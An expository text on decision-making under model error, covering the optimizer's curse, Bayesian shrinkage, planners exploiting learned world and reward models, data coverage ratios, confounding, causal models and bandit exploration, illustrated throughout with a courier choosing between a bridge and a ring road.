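Correcting the estimates can change their ranking when some are noisier than others. Suppose the prior has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Option A has an estimate of 10 with a noise standard deviation of 4, and option B has an estimate of 9 with a noise standard deviation of 1. For A, k is 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2, so its corrected value is 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 6. For B, k is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so its corrected value is 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 8.2. An agent that uses the uncorrected estimates picks A and gets 2.2 less on average than it would from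 B. The chance that A is the better option is only about 14%.

The courier's estimates are unequally noisy too, since the courier knows the ring road's value but has to estimate the bridge's. The bridge was open on 15 of 20 days, which gives an estimate of 0.75 and makes crossing look better. But suppose bridges in the region are open on 65% of days on average, and differ so little from one another that this average should count as much as thirty trips. The combined estimate is then (0.65 × 30 + 15)/50 = 0.69, so the courier should take the ring road.

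The remedy works because a corrected value is right on average for a given set of estimates, which the agent knows when it chooses, whereas an unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value, which the agent doesn't know. Let x be the whole set of estimates. The choice c depends only on x, so once x is given, c is fixed, and the expected true value of the chosen option, E[v_c | x], is its corrected value. Picking the option with the highest corrected value therefore causes no disappointment on average.

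*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) tested shrinkage on 10,000 simulated experiments. Among the experiments that passed a selection threshold, the uncorrected estimates were too high on average. Shrinkage removed this overestimation, however strict the threshold. The simulation used the true distribution of effects as its prior.

### Where the prior comes from

Real agents seldom know that distribution. Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy by asking "where do you get these pdf's?", meaning the probability distributions for the true values and the errors. A mistake in either distribution can bring the curse back. If the agent believes A's noise is 1 when it is 4, it lowers its estimate of A only to 9 and prefers A to B. If it has the noise right but believes the prior standard deviation is 10 when it is 2, the corrected values are 9.3 for A and 9.0 for B,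 and it picks A again. In an earlier version of the shrinkage paper, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) say that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the prior, arguably more so after selection.

An agent can estimate the prior from the options themselves, using a *hierarchical* model. Estimates vary partly because the options differ and partly because of noise, and when the two are independent their variances add. If the estimates for many comparable options have a variance of 5 and the noise has a variance of 1, the true values have a variance of about 4. The prior then has a standard deviation of about 2, and its mean is the average estimate. The agent still needs to know the noise variance, perhaps from repeated measurements. The options must also be comparable, and the top-ranked option may rank first because it is unlike the others. Mudd and colleagues let the amount of shrinkage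 vary between experiments to make the result less dependent on one prior.

A 2007 paper on the same problem by Gelman, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu also considers the *parametric bootstrap*. The agent treats its estimates as the true values, simulates new noisy estimates around them, and measures how much the highest simulated estimate exceeds the assumed true value of that option. It then subtracts the average excess from its original highest estimate. This method requires a model of the noise but no prior.

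An agent that makes similar decisions repeatedly can also check its calibration on the options it chose. If routes that the courier chose at an estimated value of about 8 have yielded 7.2 on average, the courier should expect 7.2 from the next such route. Checking all options, including rejected ones, wouldn't reveal the problem, because estimates that are unbiased across all options can still be too high for the chosen ones.

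This correction is accurate only for the selection process that produced the records. An agent that learned it while choosing among three equal options would subtract 0.85 standard deviations, less than half of what it needs to subtract when choosing among thirty. The records also don't show how the rejected options would have turned out, so the agent can learn from them that it expects too much, but not which option it should have taken.

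Measuring the chosen option again with new data corrects the overestimate without a prior. Mudd and colleagues trace the bias to using the same experiment both to select a treatment and to evaluate it. The error in a new measurement didn't affect the selection, so that measurement isn't biased upwards.

### When a planner does the choosing

Planners compare far more than thirty options. A courier with twenty stops and two routes to each has over a million possible plans. If all the plans were equally good and their errors independent, the best-looking one would be overrated by almost five standard deviations. Plans that share steps also share errors, which reduces the effect. But many planners improve a plan gradually, which can lead them towards errors they would be unlikely to find by trying plans at random.

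Write the model's value for a plan a as the true value plus an error:

V̂(a) = V(a) + ε(a)

A planner that follows the gradient of V̂ moves in the direction ∇V(a) + ∇ε(a). *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang et al., 2026) points out that such a planner can raise its score either by improving the plan or by moving to one the model overestimates more. Even a small error can dominate the search if it changes steeply between nearby plans. Nearly every imperfect model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, and following the error's gradient is one way an optimizer can end up at the worse policy.

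### A learned game whose monsters stopped shooting

According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, the phrase "model exploitation" became established only after *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) and a later paper by Janner and colleagues. Ha and Schmidhuber used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs across a room. The agent's reward was the number of steps it survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counted as solving the task.

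In "World Models", Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games in which the agent acted at random, and trained a neural network to predict a compressed version of the next image and whether the agent would die. They then optimized a small controller with 1,088 parameters entirely inside the network's simulation of the game.

In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the learned game's monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. These tricks don't work in the real game. The controller also had access to the predictor's internal state, which, as Ha and Schmidhuber note, made the predictor easier to manipulate.

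They countered this by adding randomness. The predictor produces a probability distribution over next images, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how random the draws from it are. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
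| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controllers with almost perfect scores in the learned game did no better in the real game than a random policy, which survived for 210 steps. With randomness set to 1.15, the learned game was harder than the real one, and the controller did better in the real game than in training. More randomness made the learned game too hard to learn from.

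The huge gap at the lowest temperature arises mainly because the monsters there never fire, whatever the agent does, rather than because of selection. The model therefore overrates practically every policy, and the optimizer has little to exploit. The fireball tricks are better evidence of exploitation, because in those runs the controller's own movements triggered the model's error. The score of 1,092 is probably a little too high too, because it is the best of five real results, though its standard error is only about 56.

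### Recent measurements of imagined and real results

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of longer search directly. Their planner steers a simulated four-legged robot through a maze by adjusting its actions until the model predicts an image close to a subgoal. They carried out its plans from 720 saved states, resetting the simulator before each one, and compared the predicted and actual distances from the subgoal. These were squared distances between image representations, not rewards. Over 90 adjustment steps, the predicted distance fell from 16.7 to 6.7, but the actual distance fell only from 25.3 to 23.4. The actual distance had already reached 23.0 after ten steps, so almost all the later improvement appeared only in the model's predictions.

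They used the same model at 300 other states to evaluate eight candidate plans from each of three sources. Optimism here is the real error minus the predicted error.

| Source of the plans | Average optimism | Rank correlation with real results | Real error of the selected plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long gradient search | 17.4 | −0.03 | 24.3 |
| Recorded actions from similar states | 1.9 | 0.41 | 30.1 |
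| Network that proposes plans for the goal | 1.2 | 0.28 | 23.0 |

The model ranked recorded actions moderately well, but it ranked the search results no better than chance. Even so, search produced better plans than the recorded actions, which had been picked without regard to the goal. An agent that compared the two sources only by how far their results fell short of the model's predictions would have chosen the recorded actions, which gave worse plans.

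More search can also improve results. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), a wider search with the same scoring raised the success rate of a single plan for pushing a block from 12.5% to 67.4%.

Other planners show little sign of exploiting the model. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the return predicted for each executed plan with the discounted return the agent then received. The predictions were too high by about 2 for every planner, which the paper attributes to a value estimate deliberately fitted to the high end of the data. The gap was nearly the same for planners that relied on random sampling and for one that added gradient optimization, so the paper found no evidence that the gradient-based planner exploited the model more. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted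 and actual returns in a task of swinging up a two-link arm, probably because its planner looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step.

Training a policy inside a model doesn't always lead to overestimation either. In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy for 200 steps of reinforcement learning using only video generated by their model. The policy's success rate in a separate physics simulator rose from 61.7% to 73.2%, while the model's estimate rose from 60.1% to 71.9%, so the estimate was slightly too low both times. However, the training run was short, and they didn't test the trained policy on a physical robot. Longer training can carry a policy further from the model's training data, and in *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) identify this drift as one reason policies succeed in the model but fail in reality.

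Ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal errors that a planner will exploit. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studied planners that score plans with a reward function learned from preferences, so the errors are in the rewards, not the predicted dynamics. Searching harder lowered the true return on every task but one. One learned reward function was 88% accurate on held-out data, but its scores for the planner's own candidate plans had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true rewards.

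A model can also be too optimistic about plans that no optimizer has selected. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that a baseline robot model overstated success mostly for weak policies, because it generated videos of completed tasks after failed grasps. For *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues altered successful robot demonstrations and ran them in a simulator to see which ones now failed. On one set of tasks, a published model scored 79% of the failures above 0.5, the study's threshold for predicting success, and was no better than chance at telling failures from successes. On a set of longer tasks, it predicted success for only 2.5% of failures, but that was because it predicted failure for nearly every demonstration, including 99.7% of the successes.

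Further training on a mixture of verified failures and successes reduced the 79% to 30% and made the model better at telling the two apart. But it also raised the share of successes rated as failures from about 31% to 38%. Xu and colleagues trace the original problem to the training data. If the data contain only one action for each situation, a model can fit them perfectly without learning what any other action would have done.

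## What the model says about situations missing from its data

A model's average error on past data weights each situation and action by how often it appears in the data. Suppose the courier's records cover 1,000 trips, 990 on the ring road and 10 over the bridge. By chance, the bridge was open on nine of those ten. The model predicts the ring road perfectly but gives the bridge a 0.90 chance of being open. The true chance is 0.65, so the error is 0.25. Averaged over all 1,000 trips, the error is 0.0025. But the model's estimated value for crossing is 9, so the courier starts to cross every day, and the average error on those trips is 0.25, a hundred times larger.

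If the data contain no examples of a situation, the prediction depends on the form of the model. The courier with only summer data predicted 0.75 for January. A model that also included temperature might fit the summer data just as well but predict 0.40 for January, so error on the summer data can't show which prediction to trust.

### The coverage ratio

Let d(s, a) be the share of its time that a policy π spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted by γ. Let ν(s, a) be the share of the training data with that state and action. The *coverage ratio* of π is the largest ratio between the two:

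C(π) = max d(s, a) / ν(s, a)

Researchers usually call this ratio the *concentrability coefficient*, as *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) does. In the courier's records, the ratio is 1/0.01 = 100 for crossing every day and about 1.01 for always taking the ring road.

The ratio limits how much the error can grow when the agent moves from the data to its own policy. Let e(s, a) be the model's error for one state and action, in total variation distance. The average error that the policy meets is then

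Σ d(s, a) e(s, a) = Σ [d(s, a)/ν(s, a)] ν(s, a) e(s, a) ≤ C(π) ē

where ē is the average error on the data. With rewards between 0 and 1, the simulation lemma turns this into an error in the policy's value of at most γC(π)ē/(1−γ)². For ē = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.09 out of 10 if the ratio is 1. If the ratio is 100, the limit is 9 out of 10, which is almost no guarantee.

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, bound what an agent can lose by planning with a model learned from a fixed set of data. If the planner finds the best policy π̂ in the model, then compared with any other policy π′ it loses at most

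γ [C(π̂) + C(π′)] ē / (1−γ)²

Ross and Bagnell also construct cases that reach this bound. C(π′) is large when the data seldom show what the better policy would do, and no method can avoid that. The planner itself can make C(π̂) large. Nobody knows in advance which policy it will choose, and if the model underestimates the costs of a rarely visited region, the planner will favour policies that go there. They give the example of a helicopter model fitted to flights near the desired path. A controller optimized in that model may fly the helicopter into conditions where the model is inaccurate.

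Sampling every state-action pair equally often keeps the ratio at or below the number of pairs, but that limit is still 5,000 with 1,000 states and 5 actions. Ross and Bagnell instead keep collecting data with each newly chosen policy as well as from a fixed exploration scheme, which removes C(π̂) from their guarantee.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Rashidinejad and colleagues proved in 2021 that when an agent can't collect more data, it is enough for its existing data to cover the optimal policy. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to the largest ratio of how often that policy does something to how often it appears in the data. If the optimal policy does something that never appears in the data, the ratio is infinite, and no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the policy that collected the data. In *Pessimistic Model-based Offline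 Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, Uehara and Sun (2021) get a guarantee of this kind by being pessimistic about unfamiliar actions.

An agent can't calculate this ratio exactly because it doesn't know the optimal policy. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends substitutes such as estimated density ratios and effective sample sizes, which measure coverage only approximately.

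### When data about one action inform another

The plain ratio can also be too strict. If the state includes the exact wind speed, tomorrow's wind of 17.3 km/h may never have occurred before, although the courier has crossed in winds of 17 and 18. Uehara and Sun point out that in large or continuous state spaces the ratio can become so big that the guarantee is empty. They replace it with one that compares errors instead of visits:

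max over candidate models of (average e² under the policy) / (average e² on the data)

Suppose the river has a north and a south bridge. The courier has crossed the north bridge on 10% of trips and taken the ring road on the rest, so the plain ratio for always crossing by the south bridge is infinite. But if every candidate model gives the two bridges the same chance of being open, a model that is wrong about the south bridge is equally wrong about the north one. The new ratio is then only 10, and records from the north bridge are enough to learn about both.

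The new ratio is never larger than the plain one, but the guarantee assumes realizability, meaning that one of the candidate models is true. If the south bridge also has to open for ships, none of them is, and more trips over the north bridge will never reveal the mistake. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) weakens the coverage requirement further by averaging over the models that remain plausible given the data, instead of taking the worst candidate.

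### Rare events

Data can cover an action well and still miss some of its important consequences. Suppose the bridge is open on 75% of days, so crossing seems to be worth 7.5. Each trip also has a 0.01 chance of an accident that reduces the payoff by a further 200. This lowers the expected value of crossing by 2, to 5.5, so the ring road is the better choice.

A courier who has crossed the bridge 100 times has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366 probability of never having had an accident. More than a third of such couriers would therefore have a model without accidents, value the bridge at about 7.5 and keep crossing. Their coverage ratio for crossing is 1, the best possible, and omitting the accident adds an error of only 0.01 in total variation distance.

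The optimizer's curse applies here too. A single accident in 100 trips lowers the estimated value to about 5.5, so most couriers who keep crossing have no accidents in their records. A courier who overestimates the risk may stop crossing and never collect the data that would correct the estimate.

A courier would need 299 trips to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one accident. The bridge is worth more than the ring road only if the chance of an accident is below 0.0025, since 0.0025 × 200 = 0.5. The courier would need about 1,200 trips without an accident to reject a higher rate at the usual 95% level.

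Evidence from other couriers or other bridges can help. If ten couriers pool 100 trips each, the probability that none of them sees an accident is only about 0.00004. Or suppose experience with other bridges suggests an accident rate of 0.01, and the courier gives this as much weight as 100 trips. After 100 trips of the courier's own without an accident, the estimate is 1/200 = 0.005. Crossing is then worth 6.5, and the courier takes the ring road. The courier would need more than 300 trips without an accident to change that choice. The result depends heavily on how much weight the courier gives to the other bridges, and the courier's own data can't determine that weight.

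### Observing an action and choosing it

Data can also mislead by leaving out what earlier decision makers knew. Suppose the bridge is open on 65% of days, and past couriers crossed only when they had heard on the radio that it was open. Their records list the route and the reward, but not the radio report. In 100 typical days they crossed 65 times, always for a reward of 10, and took the ring road 35 times for a reward of 7. A model fitted to these records predicts a reward of 10 for crossing, which matches every recorded crossing, and it predicts the ring road rewards correctly too. A new courier who has no radio and tries to cross every day gets 6.5 on average.

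The model has correctly learned P(open | cross) = 1, the chance that the bridge is open on a day when a past courier crossed. The new courier needs

P(open | do(cross)) = 0.65

where "do" means that the courier crosses regardless of what usually leads people to cross. The radio report is a *confounder*, something that is related to the outcome and also influences the action. More records of the same kind would not reduce the error.

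The coverage ratio for crossing every day is only 1/0.65, or about 1.5, which is too low to indicate a problem. The ratio reflects only the recorded variables. If the state included the radio report, the ratio would be infinite, because nobody crossed after hearing that the bridge was closed.

Suppose instead that the couriers ignored one closure report in ten, and that the records include the reports. Over 100 days there are then 68.5 crossings on average, 65 of them on an open bridge. A model that ignores the reports still puts the chance of an open bridge at 0.95. But the courier can look at crossings after each kind of report separately, and weight the results by how often each report occurs:

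0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0 = 0.65

This is called *backdoor adjustment*. It requires data about the action under every value of the confounder.

A model learned from an agent's own past experience can overestimate the value of an action that the agent took mostly when it was likely to succeed. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0. In the past, the agent has mostly hugged teddies and run from grizzlies. If its model predicts the reward from the actions alone, without taking the bear into account, it will predict a reward close to 1 for visiting the forest and hugging. Hugging whichever bear appears actually gives 0.25 on average,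 and even an agent that looks first can expect only 0.5. If staying at home is worth 0.6, the agent will wrongly choose the forest.

Rezende and colleagues call models that leave out some of the observations *partial models*, and give MuZero's as an example. They fix the problem by adding a variable to the model through which the agent's observations influence its actions. A designer can do this because they know how the agent works, but perhaps nobody knows what past couriers heard on the radio.

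The confusion can also affect an agent's beliefs while it acts. Suppose an agent trained to imitate the old records decides to cross. If it treats its own decision as evidence about the bridge, as it would a past courier's, it will conclude that the bridge is open. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls this a delusion and proposes treating the agent's own actions as interventions. The agent then keeps its estimate that the bridge is open at 0.65 when it decides to cross, and changes it only after seeing the result of crossing.

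### The Lucas critique

Economists call a related problem the *Lucas critique*, after Robert Lucas, who published it in 1976. He argued that relationships estimated under one government policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when they expect the policy to change. For example, unemployment may have been lower in past years of high inflation. If a government raises inflation permanently to exploit this, firms and workers will come to expect it, and unemployment may not fall.

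Suppose the bridge authority repairs the bridge when it expects little traffic. The courier's company delivers on weekdays, so the authority works mostly at weekends, and the bridge is open on 90% of weekdays but only 30% of weekend days. The company considers moving all its deliveries to weekends. Its model assigns a value of 3 to a weekend crossing. But once the authority learns of the new timetable, it will move the repairs to weekdays, and a weekend crossing will be worth about 9.

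If the company sent one courier over the bridge on randomly chosen weekends, it would correctly find the bridge open 30% of the time, because a few extra crossings don't change the repair schedule. The estimate becomes wrong only when the company changes its general policy, so confounding isn't the cause. Lucas's remedy was to model what stays the same when policy changes, such as people's aims and the limits on what they can do. The company would have to model how the authority chooses its repair days, and that model could be wrong too.

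### Robust agents and causal models

A *causal model* describes which variables influence which, so it can predict the effects of changes that the data don't contain. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that copes with a large enough set of changes must have learned such a model.

"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" considers an agent that makes a single decision and is told which change has been made to its environment, but gets no new training. The changes are *local interventions*, which alter one variable independently of the others, and random mixtures of these. If the agent chooses optimally after every such change, an observer can almost always use its choices to work out the causal relationships and probabilities of all the variables that influence its reward. If the agent loses up to δ compared with the best choice, the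 observer can recover an approximate model. For small δ, the error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may remain undetected. Conversely, an agent with an accurate enough causal model can choose well after such changes.

The proof finds the point at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose an examiner tells the courier that the bridge will be forced open with probability q and otherwise left alone. If the courier believes that it is normally open with probability 0.65, crossing becomes the better choice when

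q + 0.65(1−q) > 0.70

which happens when q is above 1/7. A courier who believed 0.60 would switch at q = 1/4, so the switching point reveals the belief. Other interventions reveal what the courier thinks causes what. If the examiner makes the ferry sail in high wind, a courier who thinks that ferry cancellations close the bridge will cross, whereas one who knows that the wind closes it will take the ring road.

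Richens and Everitt stress that ordinary training won't necessarily produce a causal model. Two models can fit the same observations equally well but differ in which variables influence which. If the training data can't distinguish them, the agent can't learn to adapt to every change, however much data of that kind it gets.

The theorem assumes that the agent is competent under every local intervention on every variable in the environment, and few real agents face such a test. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment variables that determine its reward. This is true for a courier whose route has no effect on the bridge, but not for the company whose delivery schedule changes the repair days. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to decisions that change the environment, because they use the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs.

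### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

A common way to look for gaps in the data is to train an *ensemble*, a set of models fitted to the same data from different random starting points or to different random samples of it. Their predictions tend to agree where data is plentiful and differ where it is sparse, so an agent can treat disagreement as a warning that data may be lacking.

But the models can agree because they all make the same mistake. Write the prediction of model i as

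truth + b + eᵢ

where b is the error they share and eᵢ is the model's own random error. Disagreement depends only on the eᵢ. Averaging many models reduces these random errors but leaves b unchanged.

Suppose five couriers each use 2,000 summer trips to estimate the chance that a bridge is open, and their models assume the same probability all year. If the true summer chance is 0.75, their estimates will typically be off by about 0.01. If the true chance in January is 0.40, they will agree closely but all be wrong about January by about 0.35. More summer data would bring their estimates closer together but leave the January error at about 0.35.

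Comparing models fitted to random samples of the data can fail to reveal errors from confounding and rare events, because all the models can make the same error. Every model fitted to the records of the couriers with radios assigns crossing a value of 10, so the models don't disagree. Similarly, if 100 trips contain no accident, no random sample of them will contain one.

Using different kinds of model helps reveal what the data leaves out. If one courier's model includes temperature and another's doesn't, their predictions may differ for January even though they match for summer. This works only if the designer includes models that differ in the relevant way, and a cause that nobody has thought of will be missing from all of them. Some differences also don't affect the agent's choice. Two models may make very different predictions about the boats under the bridge and still give the same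 value to every route, so the more useful comparison is between the values they predict for the policies the agent might choose.

### Adding data about other actions

A more direct remedy is to collect data about actions that the original data leave out. Pandya (2026), in *pico-WAM*, tested this with a small model that learns to push a T-shaped block onto a target in a simulator. Starting from every fourth state in the original 206 demonstrations, Pandya ran the simulator with randomly altered versions of the demonstrator's next eight actions and recorded 48,104 steps of extra data. Pandya then trained one model on the demonstrations alone and another on an equal mixture of demonstrations and extra data, with the same starting parameters and number of updates, and repeated this 15 times.

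| Measure | Demonstrations only | With extra data |
|---|---|---|
| Error on recorded actions, test demonstrations | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Error in the block's state, random actions | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| Rank correlation of predicted and true plan costs | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Average target overlap when planning | 43.8% | 78.4% |

Testing only on the actions recorded in the test demonstrations would have shown no difference between the models. On random actions, the first model's error was slightly higher than the 0.023 that results from assuming the agent did nothing. The overlap figures are for a planner that starts each search from an action sequence proposed by a learned policy. They measure the largest share of the target that the block covered during an episode.

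The gain is large, but planning only caught up with imitation. A policy trained just to copy the demonstrators reached an overlap of 78.3%. The planner covered more than 95% of the target in 32.8% of episodes, compared with 23.3% for the imitation policy. However, a carefully tuned imitation policy removed that advantage, and a stronger imitation method called Diffusion Policy succeeded more often than the planner. In a separate door-opening task, extra data from a noisy expert raised the planner's success rate from 78.6% to 88.2%, while imitation achieved 98.6%.

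Even with the extra data, the model overestimated how well the plans it selected would work. It predicted that they would move the block 10.9 pixels closer to the target on average, but they moved it 1.2 pixels closer. When Pandya scored the same kind of learned proposals with the simulator, overlap rose by another 12.2 percentage points, so errors in scoring plans still limited performance.

The extra data added new states as well as new actions, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Pandya's method needs a simulator that can restart from any recorded state. A team with only a physical robot would have to recreate each situation by hand, and some actions would be too dangerous to try.

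### Deciding whether to update the model or the policy

When the environment changes, an agent's model, its learned policy, or both may be out of date. Suppose the chance that a bridge is open falls from 0.90 to 0.65. Practising in the model won't help the courier if the model still uses 0.90. If the courier has already corrected the model but still crosses out of habit, the policy needs to change.

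Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025) study this problem in self-driving cars in *AdaWM*. They derive a bound on the loss after a change of task, with one term for the model's error and another for the policy's mismatch. Their method estimates both mismatches at each training step. It updates the model if the model's mismatch is more than C times the policy's, and otherwise updates the policy. Here C is a threshold set by the designer, not the coverage ratio.

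A car in the CARLA driving simulator was first trained to turn right in moderate traffic and then given four new tasks. The table shows the share of trips completed without a collision.

| Training after the change | Roundabout | Right turn, dense traffic, new town | Left turn, moderate traffic | Left turn, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Policy only | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
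| Model only | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Model and policy in turn | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| AdaWM | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Updating only the policy worked better than updating only the model at the roundabout and on the right turn, but worse on both left turns. This supports the idea that the right remedy depends on the change. AdaWM had the highest success rate on every task, though its lead over the next best method was only 0.03 on the right turn. Wang and colleagues also report much larger leads over two other driving systems, UniAD and VAD, but those systems received no further training on the new tasks.

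It is less clear that AdaWM succeeds because it diagnoses the cause correctly. Its published algorithm measures the policy's mismatch by how far the policy has moved from the original one, not by how far it is from the best policy for the new task. With the threshold C set to 100, its success rate at the roundabout was 0.45, well below the 0.72 of policy-only training, although Wang and colleagues say that a very high threshold essentially turns the method into policy-only training. Something else must therefore account for part of the difference. AdaWM also estimates the model's mismatch from trips made with the current policy, so a car that never tries a manoeuvre gets no evidence about whether its model of that manoeuvre is still right.

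## Learning from outcomes when a correct model is available

An agent collects data as it acts. If its hypotheses include the true environment, the agent can use those data to correct its model, but usually only for the actions it keeps trying.

Suppose the bridge is open with the same probability p every day, independently of other days, and the courier considers every value of p between 0 and 1. The usual way to describe beliefs about such a probability is a *Beta distribution*. Beta(α, β) gives each value of p a weight proportional to

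p^(α−1) × (1−p)^(β−1)

The courier's belief about p, the chance that the bridge is open on a given day, is a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. Its mean, α/(α+β), is the predicted chance that the bridge will be open tomorrow. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on each value of p by p after an open bridge and by 1−p after a closed one. The courier can therefore update by counting, adding 1 to α after an open bridge and 1 to β after a closed one. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains this update rule.

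A courier who starts with a Beta(15, 5) belief about the chance that a bridge is open predicts 0.75, as if the bridge had been open on 15 of 20 earlier trips. If the true chance is 0.80, the bridge will typically be open on about 160 of the next 200 trips. With exactly 160, the courier's belief becomes Beta(175, 45), which predicts 0.795.

### Why one closure is weak evidence

A courier who chooses a bridge and finds it closed has a bad outcome, but the prediction may still have been correct. A forecast that the bridge has a 0.75 probability of being open implies a closure on one day in four. Even if that forecast is exactly right, there is a 94% chance of at least one closure in ten trips.

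The strength of the evidence depends on how much more probable the closure was under a rival forecast. A 0.75 forecast that the bridge would be open gave the closure a probability of 0.25, and a 0.65 forecast would have given it 0.35, so the closure raises the odds in favour of 0.65 by a factor of only 1.4. The largest possible factor is 4, for the hypothesis that the bridge is always closed, which gives the closure a probability of 1. If the original forecast had been 0.999, the closure could have raised a rival's odds by a factor of up to 1,000.

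Good outcomes can also be evidence against a forecast. Twenty open days in a row have a probability of 0.3% if the true chance is 0.75, but 36% if it is 0.95. After twenty successful trips, the courier should therefore conclude that the forecast of 0.75 was probably too low.

Telling similar forecasts apart takes much longer. If the true chance is 0.65, the courier needs about 120 trips before the data typically favour 0.65 over 0.75 by 20 to 1.

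### Giving up too soon

Suppose the courier each morning takes the route that looks better for that trip, ignoring later ones, and can see whether the bridge is open only by going there. The bridge is closed on the first two trips. The first closure lowers the predicted chance that the bridge is open to 15/21, or 0.71, and the courier tries the bridge again. The second lowers it to 15/22, or 0.68. Crossing now seems worth 6.8, less than the ring road's 7, so the courier switches and learns nothing more about the bridge.

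If the true chance is 0.80, two closures at the start have a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and a courier who switches after them loses 1 on every later trip. The courier can also give up later. For example, if one of the first two trips falls on an open day and the other two of the first three meet closures, the prediction drops to 16/23, just under 0.70. Over an unlimited number of trips, the chance of giving up at some point is about one in four.

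A courier who makes the opposite mistake and overrates the bridge will eventually correct the error. If the true chance is 0.65, the courier keeps crossing and collecting data, and eventually switches to the ring road.

This is an example of a *bandit problem*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option it chose. Always choosing the option with the best estimate is called *greedy* choice. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) proves lower bounds on how often greedy agents settle on the worse of two options, including agents that update by Bayes' rule. According to *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), greedy agents typically have some chance of getting stuck this way when the number of options is finite. Greedy choice can still do well when very many options are nearly as good as the best one.

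### What information is worth

After the two closures, the courier's belief is Beta(15, 7). Suppose the bridge authority offers a free report on whether the bridge was open on one randomly chosen day. The report is worth nothing to the courier, because even a report of an open bridge raises the predicted probability that the bridge is open only to 16/23, and the ring road still looks better.

Two reports are both of open days with probability 15/22 × 16/23 = 0.474, and the predicted probability of an open day then rises to 17/24, or 0.708. Crossing now has an expected reward of 7.083, which is 0.083 more than the ring road. Otherwise the courier stays on the ring road. The two reports therefore add 0.474 × 0.083 = 0.04 to the expected reward of each later trip.

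In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected value by the agent's own reckoning. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. Let g(k, j) be the probability of observing result k, multiplied by the expected value of act j once the agent has seen k. An agent that chooses now has to pick one act for all results and expects

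max over j of Σₖ g(k, j)

An agent that observes first can pick a different act for each result and expects

Σₖ max over j of g(k, j)

The expected value of observing before choosing is at least as large as that of choosing immediately, because the agent that observes first could still pick the same act whatever it sees. It is strictly larger unless one act is best after every possible result. Frank Ramsey had a version of the theorem in an unpublished note from the 1920s, and Torsell finds a closely related argument in a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson.

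Skyrms states the assumptions in *The Value of Knowledge*. Besides being free, the observation must not change the world or the available acts in any way that matters. In his example from an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and proves it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. The agent must also be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. An agent that expects to misread the evidence, or to act against it, may reasonably prefer not to observe.

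The theorem also depends on the decision theory. It holds in Savage's, where an agent's choice is not evidence about the state of the world, but fails in *evidential decision theory*, where an agent values an act by what it would expect on learning that it had performed the act. Skyrms gives an example based on Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she predicted that the agent would leave a second box, containing $1,000, on the table. An evidential agent offered a free look into the closed box knows that if it looks, it will take both boxes whatever it sees. Looking would therefore be evidence that the closed box is empty, so the agent refuses to look.

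Even when all the assumptions hold, the gain from learning is an average over the outcomes the agent considers possible. Some accurate observations still make a choice worse, as the two early closures did for the courier whose bridge was really open 80% of the time.

### Ways to explore

If the authority offers no free reports, the courier can get information only by crossing the bridge. The first test crossing lowers expected reward by 7 − 6.82 = 0.18. If the bridge is open, a second one lowers it by another 0.04. Suppose the courier returns to the ring road for good after any closure and keeps crossing if both tests succeed. The tests then lower expected reward by 0.21 in total and raise it by 0.04 for each later trip, so they are worthwhile if at least six trips remain afterwards.

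*Planned exploration* compares all such plans, including the choices the agent would make after each possible result. If the prior is right, no other method has a higher expected total reward. The best plan may still end with the courier on the wrong road, because at some point too few trips remain for another test to increase the expected total. The calculation is manageable for one bridge, where only two counts matter, but with many roads the number of possible combinations of counts soon becomes far too large.

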